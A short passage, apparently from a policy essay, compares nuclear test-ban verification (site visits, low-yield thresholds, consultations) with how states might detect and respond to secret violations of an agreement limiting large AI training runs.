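They suggest that the five recognised nuclear powers agree on what counts as a test. They also propose that the United States, Russia and China open their test sites to visits from one another. If the United States insists on testing, they would rather permit very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. That would bring the rule closer to what the international network can detect, but it would also weaken the ban.

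Matching a violation would be especially awkward in AI. If one state secretly trained a forbidden model, the other could resume its own large runs, but it would start months behind and both would be back in the race they had agreed to avoid. It could instead cut off exports of chips or chip-making equipment, but that would work only if the cheating state still depended on them. In the War on the Rocks example, the two governments decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond. They would also need something milder for doubtful cases, such as the consultations that the 150-kiloton treaty allowed, so that a state that saw an unexplained row of cooling fans could ask about it before retaliating.
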